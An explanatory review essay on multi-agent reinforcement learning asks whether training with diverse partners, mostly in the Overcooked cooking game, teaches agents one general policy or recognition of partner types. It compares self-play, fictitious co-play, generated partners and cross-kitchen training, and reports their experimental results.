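# Does training with diverse partners teach an AI agent to ignore who its partner is, or to recognise partner types?

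## The question and what would count as an answer

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, artificial agents learn by trial and error in environments that contain other agents. An agent meant to work or bargain with strangers usually trains with a mixture of partners: current and earlier versions of itself, agents that learned separately, and models that imitate human players. Researchers disagree about what such training produces. The agent may learn to play the same way with everybody, or it may learn to recognise what kind of partner it has and treat each kind differently.

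Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) provide an early case in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. They used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks fill pots with onions, plate the soup and deliver it for a shared score. They recorded people playing together and trained a model to imitate them, a technique called behavioural cloning. They then trained an agent that, on four of their five kitchen layouts, began by playing only with copies of itself (self-play). Over the next few million steps the human model gradually replaced the copies, so for a long stretch the agent's partner could be either. The agent then played with real people. In a ring-shaped kitchen, it tended to fit its route to the human's when carrying onions, whereas agents trained only with other AI agents often collided with the human until the human gave way.

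These observations do not establish that the agent had recognised a human. Carroll and colleagues offer them as speculation and name a rival explanation. The human model plays more erratically than a copy of the agent would, so practice with it may have prepared the agent for a wider range of positions. They did not rule this out, but they thought it unlikely, partly because agents trained in a small population of other AI agents had the same trouble with people, even though that training should also have made them more robust.

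### The training setting

The agent under training is the *ego agent*, and the policies from which its partner comes are the *partner population*. These may be frozen self-play agents, as in the method called fictitious co-play, or models of human players. At the start of each episode (one complete game) the training procedure draws a partner z from the population with probabilities p. Let π be the ego agent's policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, and let J(π, z) be the total reward it can expect from an episode with partner z. Training then looks for

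max over π of E_{z ~ p} [ J(π, z) ]

which is the policy with the highest return averaged over the partners it might get. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, train with this objective, where z stands for hidden traits such as how fast the partner works.

A policy that solves the problem is a *best response* to the population. The formula neither requires recognition nor rules it out. Telling partners apart helps only to the extent that it raises the average return, and it can have a drawback, because an agent that has to adapt during play may get a lower return with a given partner than a specialist trained for that partner alone (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026, *ConventionPlay*).

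The agent's memory partly determines what it can find out about its partner. A *feed-forward* policy chooses each action from the current observation only. A *recurrent* policy also keeps an internal state, which it updates at every step, so something the partner did at the start of the episode can affect a choice near the end.

The kind of game also matters. Overcooked is a *common-payoff game*: both players receive the same reward, so a partner's mistake hurts both. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with a small decision tree in which an agent aims for a joint reward of 8, expecting the human to choose sensibly, and gets 1 when the human does not. In a *mixed-motive game*, the players' interests partly conflict. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, which the agents in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) play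 for 100 rounds at a time. In each round, two cooperators get 1 point each and two defectors get 0, while a defector who meets a cooperator gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. An agent that can predict its partner in this game can use that knowledge to cooperate safely, but also to exploit the partner.

### Two senses of "ignoring identity"

The claim that an agent ignores its partner's identity can mean two different things, and the debate often runs them together.

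One concerns labels. A *label* is a visible or stated mark of identity, such as a colour, a name or the word "human", that is not itself behaviour in the game. Write ℓ for the label and h for the history, meaning everything else the agent has observed and done so far in the episode. A policy is *label-blind* if, for every history and every label,

π(a | h, ℓ) = π(a | h)

so that the probability of each action a stays the same when the experimenter repaints or renames the partner.

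The other sense is much stronger. An *identity-invariant* policy also disregards what the history reveals about the partner. If s is the present situation in the game, then

π(a | h, ℓ) = π(a | s)

whatever history led to s. Every identity-invariant policy is label-blind, but a label-blind policy can be as sensitive to its partner as one likes.

*Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) uses a toy game that shows the gap. Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four signals. Bob sees the signal and either guesses the number, gaining 1 point if he is right and losing 1 if he is wrong, or bails out and scores 0. He then learns the true number, and the game runs for 16 rounds. Each Alice has her own code. The code is a *convention*, one of several workable ways to coordinate that succeeds only if both partners follow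 it. If every code is equally likely, a Bob who treats each round as the first will guess right one time in four and lose half a point per guess on average, so he does best to bail out every time. A Bob who remembers that this Alice used signal A for the number 1 can guess correctly the next time she sends A. His policy is label-blind, because he has no name or colour to identify her by, but what he does still depends on which Alice he has.

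This second Bob is a *partner classifier*, a policy that separates partners into types and acts differently towards each. A *partner type* is a kind of partner defined by how it behaves (its code, its speed, its readiness to cooperate), whether or not anything visible marks it. The sorting may happen in a dedicated module, as in the agent built by Ni and colleagues. They group the training partners into clusters, train a separate policy for each cluster, and add a component that infers during play which cluster a new partner most resembles. The sorting may also happen in the memory of a single network. The agents of Weis and colleagues play half their episodes against other learning agents and half against fixed opponents, and they receive no identifiers. When the researchers trained one such agent against the fixed opponents only, it still classified its partners, moving within a single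 episode towards the best response to whichever opponent it had.

The fixed opponents are at the lower limit of the definition. Each consists of five probabilities of cooperating: one for the opening round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Such a player may treat a cooperator and a defector very differently, but it keeps no information from before the previous round, so calling it a classifier would stretch the word.

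Feed-forward policies, such as the Overcooked agent's, are hard to classify. The agent's network takes in a map of the current kitchen and has no memory, so the agent cannot gather evidence about its partner over the episode. But the map shows where the human is standing and which pot the human has begun to fill, and these details are clues about the partner as well as facts about the game. In a kitchen with two pots, self-play agents used only the top one and waited there while the human filled the other. The agent trained with the human model used both, depending on the circumstances.

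Such a policy technically meets the definition of identity-invariant, provided that its input includes no partner label and s covers everything on the map. If the same onions are in the same pot, it will act the same way whoever put them there. Over a whole episode it can still behave differently with different partners, because they leave it in different situations. This is enough to explain much of what observers describe as adapting to a partner. When a partner's actions leave lasting traces, such as onions in a pot, the policy can also use the state of the kitchen as a partial substitute for memory.

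### Four tests

The score with each partner is the easiest thing to measure but the weakest evidence. *Who Needs to Know?* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2023) shows why with a common-payoff game. The ego agent picks A or B, and its partner picks C or D. They score 1 if the choices are A and C or B and D, and 0 otherwise. If one partner always picks C and another always picks D, an agent that recognises them and plays A with the first and B with the second scores 1 with both. An agent that tosses a coin every time scores one half on average with both. Each agent scores equally well with the two partners, even though only the first agent treats them differently.

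Unequal scores don't show that the ego agent treats its partners differently, either. Suppose one partner always plays C and another plays C 70% of the time and D otherwise. A is the best response to both, so the ego agent has no reason to distinguish them, yet it scores 1 with the first and averages 0.7 with the second. Lauffer and colleagues call two partners *strategically equivalent* when they have the same set of best responses, and note that equivalent partners can still bring different payoffs. Scores are informative only when compared with a benchmark. If two partners require incompatible responses and the ego agent does nearly as well with each as a specialist does, it must be reacting to something that distinguishes them, though the scores don't show what.

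Changing the partner mid-episode tests the behaviour more directly. Mon-Williams and colleagues let their ego agent assign its Overcooked partner to one of two jobs, preparing ingredients or serving soup. Halfway through a 600-step episode, they replaced a partner who was fast at preparing and slow at serving with one who was slow at preparing and fast at serving. The ego agent then assigned the new partner mostly to serving, and soup production picked up again. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) describes a similar test, in which a partner with different behavioural preferences takes over halfway through.

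Recovery of this kind shows that the agent's choices depend on its current partner. It does not show that the agent sorts partners into types, since the agent could also recover by keeping a running estimate of its partner's speed. Without a memoryless agent for comparison, recovery does not show that the agent uses memory either. In the experiment by Mon-Williams and colleagues, half of the training episodes could already contain a switch, so the result shows that agents can learn to handle a change of partner, but not that variety between episodes is enough to teach them this. A failure to recover does not prove invariance, because an agent that classified its partner in the first minute and never updated the classification would fail just as badly.

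A *linear probe* is a simple classifier trained to predict the partner's type from the agent's internal state, recorded over many episodes. If the probe does well on episodes it was not fitted to, the internal state contains information about the partner's type, but the agent may not use it. Mon-Williams and colleagues could read partner speed to some degree even from an agent that had trained with only one partner and so had never needed to tell partners apart. A network that tracks the soup's progress will carry some information about the partner's speed as a by-product. To show that the agent uses the information, an experimenter has to alter the relevant part of the internal state and see whether the actions change. A probe that finds nothing is also inconclusive, because the network may hold the information in a form that a linear classifier cannot pick out.

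The direct test of label-blindness is to swap partners' labels while keeping their behaviour fixed. In *Statistical Discrimination in Learning Agents*, Duéñez-Guzmán, McKee and colleagues (2021) designed an environment that separates a partner's colour, badge and conduct. Six players pair up to row boats across a river. Colour may correlate with good or bad rowing in the training population, while a badge identifies an individual only within an episode. All the agents they trained relied heavily on colour when it predicted conduct, though recurrent agents did so less. If recolouring a partner changes the ego agent's choices, the policy is not label-blind. If the choices stay the same, the policy is label-blind, but it may still classify partners thoroughly by conduct. An agent following one strategy that Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues analyse picks its first partner by colour, then stays or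 leaves depending on how that partner rows, so a swap would change the first choice but might have no visible effect later.

With language models, the label can be a sentence in the prompt. In *The AI in the Mirror* (2025), models play a repeated public goods game, where each decides how much to contribute to a common pot, and are told that they are playing either another AI agent or themselves. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), agents that typically defect in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperate more as the similarity score they receive rises. These experiments show that a statement about the partner can change behaviour. However, they isolate the label's effect only if the partner's moves are fixed in advance. When both players are live models and both read the label, the partner's behaviour may change too.

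Adding labels during training tests whether they change what agents learn, which a swap on a finished agent would not detect. Weis and colleagues found that they can. In a variant of their experiment, agents trained with labels ended in mutual defection, whereas unlabelled agents had learned to cooperate.

### Three positions

The case for *one general policy* is that a best response to a sufficiently varied population will be a single robust way of playing. Ni and colleagues call this a "static, generalist policy" and consider it a defect. The case for *partner recognition* is that varied partners push an agent with memory to infer which partner it has and respond accordingly, as Weis and colleagues argue from the Prisoner's Dilemma. A third view is that *the task decides*, with recognition developing only where differences between partners change what the ego agent should do. For example,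 when Mon-Williams and colleagues made their ego agent faster, it needed its partner less and settled on a policy that did not depend on the partner's properties at all.

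## How agents are trained with mixed partners

In *ad-hoc teamwork*, an agent must cooperate with unfamiliar partners without agreeing on anything beforehand. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) describes training with a diverse population of teammates as a dominant approach to this problem. The main procedures all search for a best response to a partner population, but differ in where the partners come from.

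### The cooking game

Most of this work uses the Overcooked environment that Carroll and colleagues built. Two cooks share a small kitchen laid out on a grid. At each time step, a cook can move one cell in any of four directions, stand still, or interact with whatever is in front of it. To make a soup, the cooks put three onions in a pot and wait 20 steps. One cook then fetches a plate, collects the soup and carries it to the serving counter. Each delivery earns both cooks 20 points, and an episode in the original study lasts 400 steps.

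Each of the five standard kitchens has a different coordination problem. In Cramped Room the cooks easily bump into each other. In Asymmetric Advantages they work in separate areas, one close to the onions and the other close to the serving counter. Coordination Ring is a narrow loop where the cooks block each other unless both go clockwise or both go anticlockwise. Forced Coordination puts the ingredients on one side of a wall of counters and the pots on the other, so neither cook can make soup alone. In Counter Circuit a cook can carry onions round a central counter, but the pair does better by passing them across it.

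### Self-play and population play

In self-play, both cooks run the same policy. The training algorithm adjusts that policy after each batch of episodes to earn more reward, so the partner changes whenever the agent does. Self-play had already produced very strong players of competitive games such as Go, where an opponent's mistake can only help the agent.

In Overcooked, self-play agents scored very well with copies of themselves but far worse with a model of human play. In the Cramped Room layout, they always carried soup to the serving counter along the same route, even when a person stood in the way. Carroll and colleagues observed that people learned to stay out of the way. An agent's score with a human partner therefore partly measures how well the human adapted to the agent.

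Population play trains several agents by pairing them with one another. Its designers hoped that an agent with several partners would rely less on one way of playing. Carroll and colleagues used a population of three. They trained every pairing, replaced the worst agent with a copy of the best one using slightly different training settings, and repeated the cycle. These agents had the same trouble playing with people as self-play agents did.

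Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, trained 32 agents together in random pairs. These agents did better than self-play agents, and Strouse and colleagues suspect that an earlier population of three was too small. They also point out that when agents share a reward and learn together, training pushes them all to play the same way, however many there are. A population of 32 may therefore be little more varied than a single self-play agent.

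### Training with a model of human players

Carroll and colleagues expected agents to cooperate better with people if they trained with a partner that behaved like a person. For each kitchen, they collected about 16 games between pairs of people. They used half of the games to train a model for the agent to practise with, and the other half to train a separate model for testing the agent. Each model is a small feed-forward network. It takes in a description of the kitchen, including the positions of the other player and of the nearest onion, plate and pot, and gives a probability for each of the six actions. The models sometimes got stuck, so the researchers made them act at random after three steps in the same position.

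The agent then trains with the human model as its partner, while the model stays fixed. Strouse and colleagues call this *behavioural cloning play*.

Carroll and colleagues began with self-play because, in most kitchens, an agent that trained with a competent human model from the start learned to leave the cooking to its partner, since it received the reward anyway. In Cramped Room, the agent had stopped training with copies of itself by step 3 million, and the human model was its only partner from then on. The mixed population was therefore temporary, and by the end of training the agent was not rewarded for telling a human-like partner from a copy of itself.

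In a study with 60 people, this agent outscored both the self-play and the population-trained agents in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the other two. Its overall advantage was significant after the researchers excluded 41 uncooperative games, having noticed that many participants were mainly testing how the agent would react. With those games included, the advantage over self-play was not quite significant (p = 0.06).

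### Fictitious co-play

Strouse and colleagues wanted to train agents without human data. They reasoned that a good partner has to cope with people who differ in skill and in the conventions they follow, such as whether two walkers who meet head-on both step to their left or both to their right. *Fictitious co-play* (FCP) uses a different source for each kind of variation.

The procedure has two stages. In the first, 32 agents learn separately by self-play. They differ only in their random initial network weights, but this can be enough to lead them to different conventions. The researchers save copies of each agent, called checkpoints, at regular intervals and keep three per agent: the untrained agent, the agent at about half of its final reward, and the fully trained agent. This gives 96 partners without any extra training.

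In the second stage, a new agent learns to play with this pool. Each episode pairs it with a partner drawn from the pool. The partners are frozen, so they cannot adapt to the new agent as they could in population play. The new agent has a recurrent network that also receives the agent's previous action and reward, so it can gather evidence about a partner during an episode. A single agent learns all five kitchens, whereas Carroll and colleagues trained one agent per kitchen.

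To find out which kind of variation mattered, Strouse and colleagues trained a new agent with only the 32 fully trained partners, leaving out the early checkpoints. They also tried varying how wide the partners' networks were and whether they had memory. The table shows the mean number of soups the pair delivered in 540 steps across the kitchens. None of the test partners had appeared in training.

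| Test partner | Full FCP | No early checkpoints | Varied networks | Varied networks, no early checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model of human play | 10.6 | 4.7 | 9.9 | 7.0 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 11.1 | 8.6 |
| Untrained (random) agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 | 3.2 |

Without early checkpoints, deliveries with the human model fell by more than half, and deliveries with random partners fell to almost none. Varied networks made up for some of the loss but added nothing when the early checkpoints were present.

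The number of partners mattered much less than including beginners among them. Trained with only four self-play agents and their checkpoints, FCP made 8.4 deliveries with the human model, compared with 4.7 when trained with 32 experts and no beginners. The score levelled off at around 32 agents.

In these kitchens, variety in partners' skill helped more than a larger number of independently learned conventions. This matters for the question of recognition because an agent can cope with weak partners without identifying them. If it does whatever job is still undone, it will do most of the work beside an idle cook and less beside a busy one. Conventions are harder to handle this way, since in a ring-shaped kitchen the agent has to go in the same direction as its partner.

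### The study with human players

Strouse and colleagues then recruited 114 people online. Each played 20 one-minute games, four in each kitchen, and earned ten cents per soup. Their partners came from the different training methods, in random order. After every second game, participants said which of their last two partners they preferred and how strongly.

Teams of a person and an FCP agent delivered more soups than teams with agents trained by self-play, population play or behavioural cloning play (p < 0.001 in each case). Removing the early checkpoints again made the FCP agent much worse. Participants also preferred FCP to every alternative, but the preference over behavioural cloning play was only just significant (p = 0.047), and people sometimes favoured other agents in Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination. They liked the behavioural cloning play agent better than the population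 play agent, although the two did not differ significantly in deliveries.

The comparison does not settle whether human data are worth collecting. The human model in this study learned from less data than the one Carroll and colleagues used, about 12,000 recorded steps per kitchen instead of 18,000, although Strouse and colleagues saw no noticeable drop in its performance. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) added a harder kitchen in which players choose between onion and tomato soup. There, training with a cloned human model beat FCP and the other established methods tested.

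### A general policy or an adaptive one?

Strouse and colleagues write that an FCP agent "must learn to adapt to partners" because its partners are frozen. They also write that FCP agents "learn a general policy across a range of strategies and skills".

The descriptions are compatible if the general policy contains a rule such as "go round the ring the way my partner is going", which applies to every partner and still responds to each. But "general policy" could also describe an agent that uses the same routine with every partner, if that routine happens to work with most of them. Comparing average deliveries would not distinguish these two agents.

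The behaviour that Strouse and colleagues recorded is only weak evidence of whether the FCP agent recognises partner types or ignores who its partner is. In kitchens with two pots, the FCP agent used one pot for about 55% of its cooking and the other for 45%, close to the human pattern, while the other agents strongly favoured a single pot. An agent that worked out each partner's favourite pot could produce these figures, but so could one that always went to whichever pot needed filling. The FCP agent also moved more than the others in every kitchen except Forced Coordination, which suggests that people blocked its way less often. It could have avoided them by reacting to where they were standing at that moment.

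To explain FCP's success, Strouse and colleagues ran experiments that varied the partners but kept the learner's design the same. They did not compare it with a learner without memory, so the experiments cannot show whether the learner used its memory to keep track of its partner.

Yan, Guo and colleagues (2023), by contrast, object in *An Efficient End-to-End Training Approach for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* that population methods, including FCP, "only learn a single response for all partners in the population". They give this as a reason for building their own method, which includes a component that predicts the partner's actions.

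The ambiguity predates FCP. Carroll and colleagues praised their agent for adapting to people, but when discussing future work, they called it static and suggested that a later agent might choose among several human models during play.

### Making the partners more varied

Later methods mostly keep the aim of FCP and change how the partners come about. Some make the partners in the pool more different from one another. Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, do this with a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its choices over the available actions. They average the policies of all n partners in a given situation s,

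π̄(a | s) = (1/n) Σᵢ πᵢ(a | s)

and reward the partners for keeping the entropy of this average high as well as for delivering soup. An action that is rare across the population earns a larger bonus, which discourages the partners from settling on the same routine.

Zhao and colleagues wanted both variety between partners and unpredictability within each one, but their bonus does not separate the two. Suppose one partner always turns left at a junction and another always turns right. Their average policy is an even split, which has the highest possible entropy for two actions. Two partners who each toss a coin have the same average policy and earn the same bonus, but they behave alike, so an agent has no partner types to recognise. With the two largest bonus weights, the population's entropy in Counter Circuit reached 1.791. The maximum for six actions is about 1.792, so the average policy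 there was almost the same as choosing at random.

Zhao and colleagues also changed how often the agent meets each partner. An agent that maximises its average return may concentrate on easy partners and neglect difficult ones. They therefore gave the partners with whom it scored worst a higher chance of selection. Taken to its limit, this replaces the average in the training objective with the worst case:

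max over π of minᵢ J(π, zᵢ)

When the test partner was a model of human play, their method beat an FCP agent in all five kitchens, though it trained with five self-play agents and the checkpoints of those agents, while the FCP agent trained with ten. They too describe the result in both ways. The agent learns a policy "generally suitable" for every strategy in the population, and in Coordination Ring it delivers soup clockwise or anticlockwise depending on where the human stands, which requires no memory of the partner.

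### Generating new partners

Even a varied fixed pool contains a limited number of partners, so Liang and colleagues replace it with a generative model that can produce new ones. They train the model on recorded games played by people or by an existing population of agents. An encoder network compresses a whole game into a short list of numbers, z, that captures the player's style. A decoder network learns to predict that player's next action from z and the game so far. A penalty during training keeps the distribution of z close to a standard bell curve, so that a random draw from the curve gives a plausible player. To train the agent, they draw a new z for each episode and use the decoder as the partner.

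When a few dozen human games are available, Liang and colleagues can draw partners from the region of z that those games occupy, and they also adjust the networks to fit the human data. In tests with 80 people, agents trained with generated partners scored higher than agents trained directly with the populations used to generate those partners.

In the standard version, the ego agent never sees z. It can either infer its partner's style from the partner's behaviour or find a way of playing that works across the whole range of styles, and the training procedure does not determine which. Because styles vary continuously, there may be no distinct partner types to recognise. The generated partners also depend on the original data. One population, trained with a method that rewards agents for being incompatible with one another, never learned to use tomatoes in the harder kitchen, and the model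 trained on its games produced no partners that used them either.

Yan and colleagues dispense with the pool altogether. At every step, their partner's action probabilities are a mixture of the agent's own current policy and random choice:

π_partner = ε · π_random + (1 − ε) · π_ego

With ε at one half, the partner acts at random about half of the time and otherwise plays as a copy of the agent would. This takes much less time than building a population. Yan and colleagues report that training an agent for one kitchen takes more than 15 hours with Zhao and colleagues' method and less than one hour with self-play. To compensate for the simple partner, they add a network that predicts the partner's next action from its recent ones and passes the prediction to the agent's policy. This is a form of partner modelling, but it does not assign the partner to a type.

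The right amount of randomness depends on the kitchen and the stage of training, so a fixed ε won't always be suitable. In *Unsupervised Partner Design Enables Robust Ad-hoc Teamwork*, Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2025) draw a new ε between 0 and 1 for each candidate partner. They also give some candidates a lasting bias towards certain actions, such as moving left. The agent plays ten trial episodes with each candidate, and the procedure keeps the candidates with whom the agent's returns vary most. When returns vary little, the pair nearly always fails or nearly always succeeds, and in either case the agent can learn little from that partner. The researchers repeat the selection throughout training, so the partners change as the agent improves.

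Ruhdorfer and colleagues tested their agents with unfamiliar partners, including cooks who handled only onions, cooks who never moved, and skilled agents with incompatible habits. Self-play averaged 40.4 points over the five kitchens and FCP 45.2, compared with 67.8 for the method of Zhao and colleagues, 76.8 for that of Yan and colleagues, and 94.4 for Ruhdorfer and colleagues' own. FCP had a pool of 48 self-play agents and up to twice as many training steps, yet it scored below self-play in Cramped Room. The 2019 and 2021 results therefore no longer show what agents can do, but the order of the newer methods is less certain because this comparison leaves out the generative approach of Liang and colleagues. The 2026 version of *Unsupervised Partner Design Enables Robust Ad-hoc Teamwork* also reports strong results in Level-Based Foraging, a game in which agents gather food together.

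Some of the lead over FCP may come from built-in partner modelling rather than from the training partners. Ruhdorfer and colleagues gave every agent the same kind of recurrent network, but they added the action-prediction component only to their own agent and to that of Yan and colleagues. The difference between 76.8 and 94.4 is easier to interpret, because both of those agents had the component but trained with different partners. Drawing partners at random from the wider range, without the selection step, still earned 90.0.

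The partners in that wider range differ mainly in competence and in simple leanings towards particular actions. Ruhdorfer and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest that richer generators could produce partners with different preferences, intentions or goals.

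## The case for one general policy

Engineers who want a vision system to recognise a cup from any angle train it on pictures taken from many angles, so that it can't rely on features visible from only one. This technique is called *domain randomisation*. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) applied the same idea to partners in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. They argued that a policy should be invariant to how its partner chooses between options that are equivalent in the game, such as passing on the left or on the right. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, describe population training as "domain randomization for partners".

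Training rewards the ego agent for its average score over all its partners. Suppose a habit gains 2 points with one partner in ten and loses 1 point with each of the others. It lowers the average score by 0.7 points an episode (0.1 × 2 − 0.9 × 1), so training tends to remove it. A habit that gains half a point with every partner raises the average, so training tends to keep it. In principle, the agent could use the first habit only with the partner it suits, but it would have to identify that partner early enough to benefit, and it would meet that partner in only a tenth of its training episodes. If one way of playing scores nearly as well with every partner as play adapted to each, the agent gains little by identifying its partner.

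The comparison with camera angles is imperfect because the right move in a game may depend on who the partner is, while a cup's identity doesn't depend on the camera angle. The case for a general policy is therefore strongest in games where the current situation is enough to determine the right move, whichever partner helped create it.

### The Button Game

Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, designed a very small game of this kind. Alice sees either a cat or a dog and presses one of N buttons. One of 2N light bulbs then comes on, and Bob, who sees only the bulbs, guesses the animal. Both players gain 10 points if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Number the buttons from 0, let a be the button that Alice presses, and let b be 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog. The bulb that lights up is number

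2a + b

Button 3, for example, lights bulb 6 for a cat and bulb 7 for a dog. Since 2a is always even, an even bulb means a cat and an odd bulb means a dog whichever button Alice chose, and she can't mislead Bob.

Gessler and colleagues trained ten pairs of agents by self-play. The agents succeeded with their training partners but failed with partners from other pairs. Each Alice had settled on particular buttons, so her Bob had learned to respond only to the corresponding bulbs. With another Alice, he saw bulbs he had no practice with. The rules of the game fix what each bulb means, so the new pairs failed because Bob lacked practice, not because their conventions conflicted.

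The researchers also trained a Bob with an Alice who pressed buttons at random, and he then scored perfectly with all ten self-play Alices. Every bulb had come up during his training, so he had learned the right answer to each. His policy is fully identity-invariant because it depends only on the bulb in front of him, not on which Alice he is playing with.

The random Alice is a single partner. Ten Alices, each with a favourite button, could have taught Bob the same thing if their favourites covered all the buttons. Someone comparing those ten partners with one self-play partner might then credit the variety of partners, although Bob only needed to see every bulb.

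In Ni and colleagues' guessing game, by contrast, each Alice has her own code, so a Bob without memory can't use his practice with the signals to work out what a new Alice means. Whether a general policy is enough therefore depends on which of the two games a task resembles.

### Self-play from unfamiliar positions

Gessler and colleagues suspected that Overcooked resembles the Button Game. They had tried the agents that Carroll and colleagues put online, including the one trained with a human model. Even in Cramped Room, the agents got stuck when a person did something unusual, such as leaving plates on several counters. Some stood in a corner, and others kept putting down the same onion and picking it up again. The agents could do every step of making soup, but seemed to get stuck when the kitchen looked different from those in training.

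To test this, the researchers exposed agents to unfamiliar kitchen states without training them with unfamiliar partners. They trained ten agents in ten rounds. At the start of each round, every agent played with every other, and the researchers stored every tenth state of these games, including the position of both cooks and everything in the kitchen. Each agent then trained by self-play, but its episodes began from states drawn at random from this store. An agent and its copy might start partway through a task that two other agents had begun. The agents never learned while playing with a different policy. Ten more agents trained by ordinary self-play for the same number of steps.

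The table shows the agents' average scores when they play with copies of themselves and in *cross-play*, where they play with separately trained agents from the same group of ten.

| Kitchen | Ordinary: own copy | Ordinary: cross-play | Gap | Stored starts: own copy | Stored starts: cross-play | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 2 | 259 | 255 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 0 | 277 | 276 | 1 |
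| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 118 | 269 | 198 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 61 | 200 | 193 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 104 | 184 | 140 | 44 |

Two kitchens had almost no gap to begin with. In Forced Coordination, the stored starting states removed nearly all of the gap. Some pairings in that kitchen had previously averaged less than one soup, but with the stored states no pairing failed completely in any kitchen.

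These agents had feed-forward networks, so they had no memory of their partner. They also had no partner types to learn during training, since each agent was always paired with a copy of itself. Their gains must have come from handling a wider range of situations.

Gessler and colleagues also explain why memory matters so little here. Both cooks can see the whole kitchen, so at any moment each can work out a good joint plan and carry out its own part. If the partner does something else, the cook can plan again from the new state of the kitchen. The two fail only if they pick plans that clash immediately, such as walking towards each other in a narrow corridor.

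Much of the benefit that researchers have credited to diverse partners may come from wider coverage of situations. A population of diverse partners exposes the ego agent to unfamiliar behaviour and to the unfamiliar situations that such behaviour creates. Self-play from stored states provides only the situations, and in these kitchens they were enough for a large improvement. This explanation would fit the finding that fictitious co-play depends heavily on its clumsy early checkpoints, which presumably leave kitchens in many different states. But the experiment did not include fictitious co-play in these kitchens, so it doesn't measure how much of that method's success comes from coverage.

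Two of the gaps also remain large. The gap shrank by 87% in Forced Coordination, but by 58% in Counter Circuit and only 40% in Coordination Ring, so Gessler and colleagues' statement that they "nearly close" it in every kitchen is true only of the first. Part of the reason is that the agents also became better at playing with their own copies. Cross-play in Coordination Ring rose to 198, close to the 214 that ordinary agents had scored with their copies, but the improved agents still scored 71 points less with strangers than with their own copies. Counter Circuit and Coordination Ring both offer a choice of direction around a loop, so some of the remaining loss may come from real clashes of convention.

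The test partners were not entirely unfamiliar either. The stored states came from games between the same ten agents that later met in cross-play, so each agent had practised in situations that its test partners produced. All ten had also learned by the same method. Gessler and colleagues acknowledge that people and agents trained in other ways vary more in skill and strategy, which makes unfamiliar situations a harder problem.

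### Varying the kitchen instead of the partner

If coverage is what matters, an agent might get it from varied environments without varied partners. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) trained agents purely by self-play, but in a new environment each episode.

Jha and colleagues began with a small game on an open grid. Two agents start on opposite sides and lose a point at every step, but gain 3 points a step while standing on different green squares. In the fixed version, both squares are equally far from both agents, so the pair has to settle who goes up and who goes down. The researchers trained one set of agents by self-play in this version, another by fictitious co-play, and a third by self-play with the agents and squares in random positions. The third set did best in the fixed version with partners it hadn't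 trained with, even though the random positions never included that version. It scored 0.931, on a scale where an agent that responded perfectly to its partner would score 0.955. On 100 new arrangements it scored 0.966.

This is probably because agents are unlikely to learn a rule such as "I take the top square" when positions are random. In most arrangements one agent is closer to one of the squares, and the rule "take the square that the other isn't heading for" works in all of them.

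The advantage of training on random positions shrank when the game had more solutions. Jha and colleagues added two pink squares, so that a pair could meet its goal on either colour and had four workable strategies instead of two. In the fixed version, agents trained on random positions still did best with strangers, but their score of 0.404 left most of the problem unsolved. Fictitious co-play scored 0.251 and ordinary self-play scored 0.083.

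For Overcooked, the researchers wrote a program that can generate up to 1.16 × 10¹⁷ solvable kitchens. It takes the walls of one of the five standard kitchens, places the pots, onions, plates and serving counters at random, and sometimes rotates the result. It discards any kitchen whose contents match those of a standard one. All agents trained for 3 billion steps. In cross-play on the five standard kitchens, agents trained only on generated kitchens beat agents trained on the test kitchen itself, whether the latter used self-play, fictitious co-play or Yan and colleagues' method, which mixes random actions into the partner's play. In 100 newly generated kitchens, agents trained on a single kitchen with fictitious co-play or Yan and colleagues' method scored zero.

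Separately trained agents could score well in cross-play just because they had all learned the same convention, such as moving clockwise. To check for this, Jha and colleagues also paired agents trained by different methods. In the standard kitchens, their agents did about as well with these partners as the population-trained agents did. In Counter Circuit, a self-play agent that had learned to circulate clockwise struggled with one that had learned to circulate anticlockwise, but an agent trained across kitchens could work with either.

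Jha and colleagues then ran a study with 80 people, half of whom played in Counter Circuit and half in Coordination Ring. The agent trained across kitchens had never seen either one, but it scored significantly higher with these people than the fictitious co-play agent, which had trained in the kitchen it was tested on. It scored lower than the agent trained with Yan and colleagues' method, but people rated it the most adaptive and least frustrating partner, and it collided with them least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that it had learned a general norm of keeping out of others' way. If so, it could seem to respond to each person while following the same rule with all of them.

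It is less clear that this agent ignores its partner than in the experiment with stored states, because its recurrent network gives it memory. Training failed without memory; in the grid game, agents that lacked it never achieved a positive score in 300 million steps. Jha and colleagues included memory so that the agent could learn within an episode, but they did not test what the memory stores. The agent may use it to track where its partner is heading, which a single snapshot of the grid doesn't show. It would then be responding to its partner's behaviour, but not necessarily sorting partners into types.

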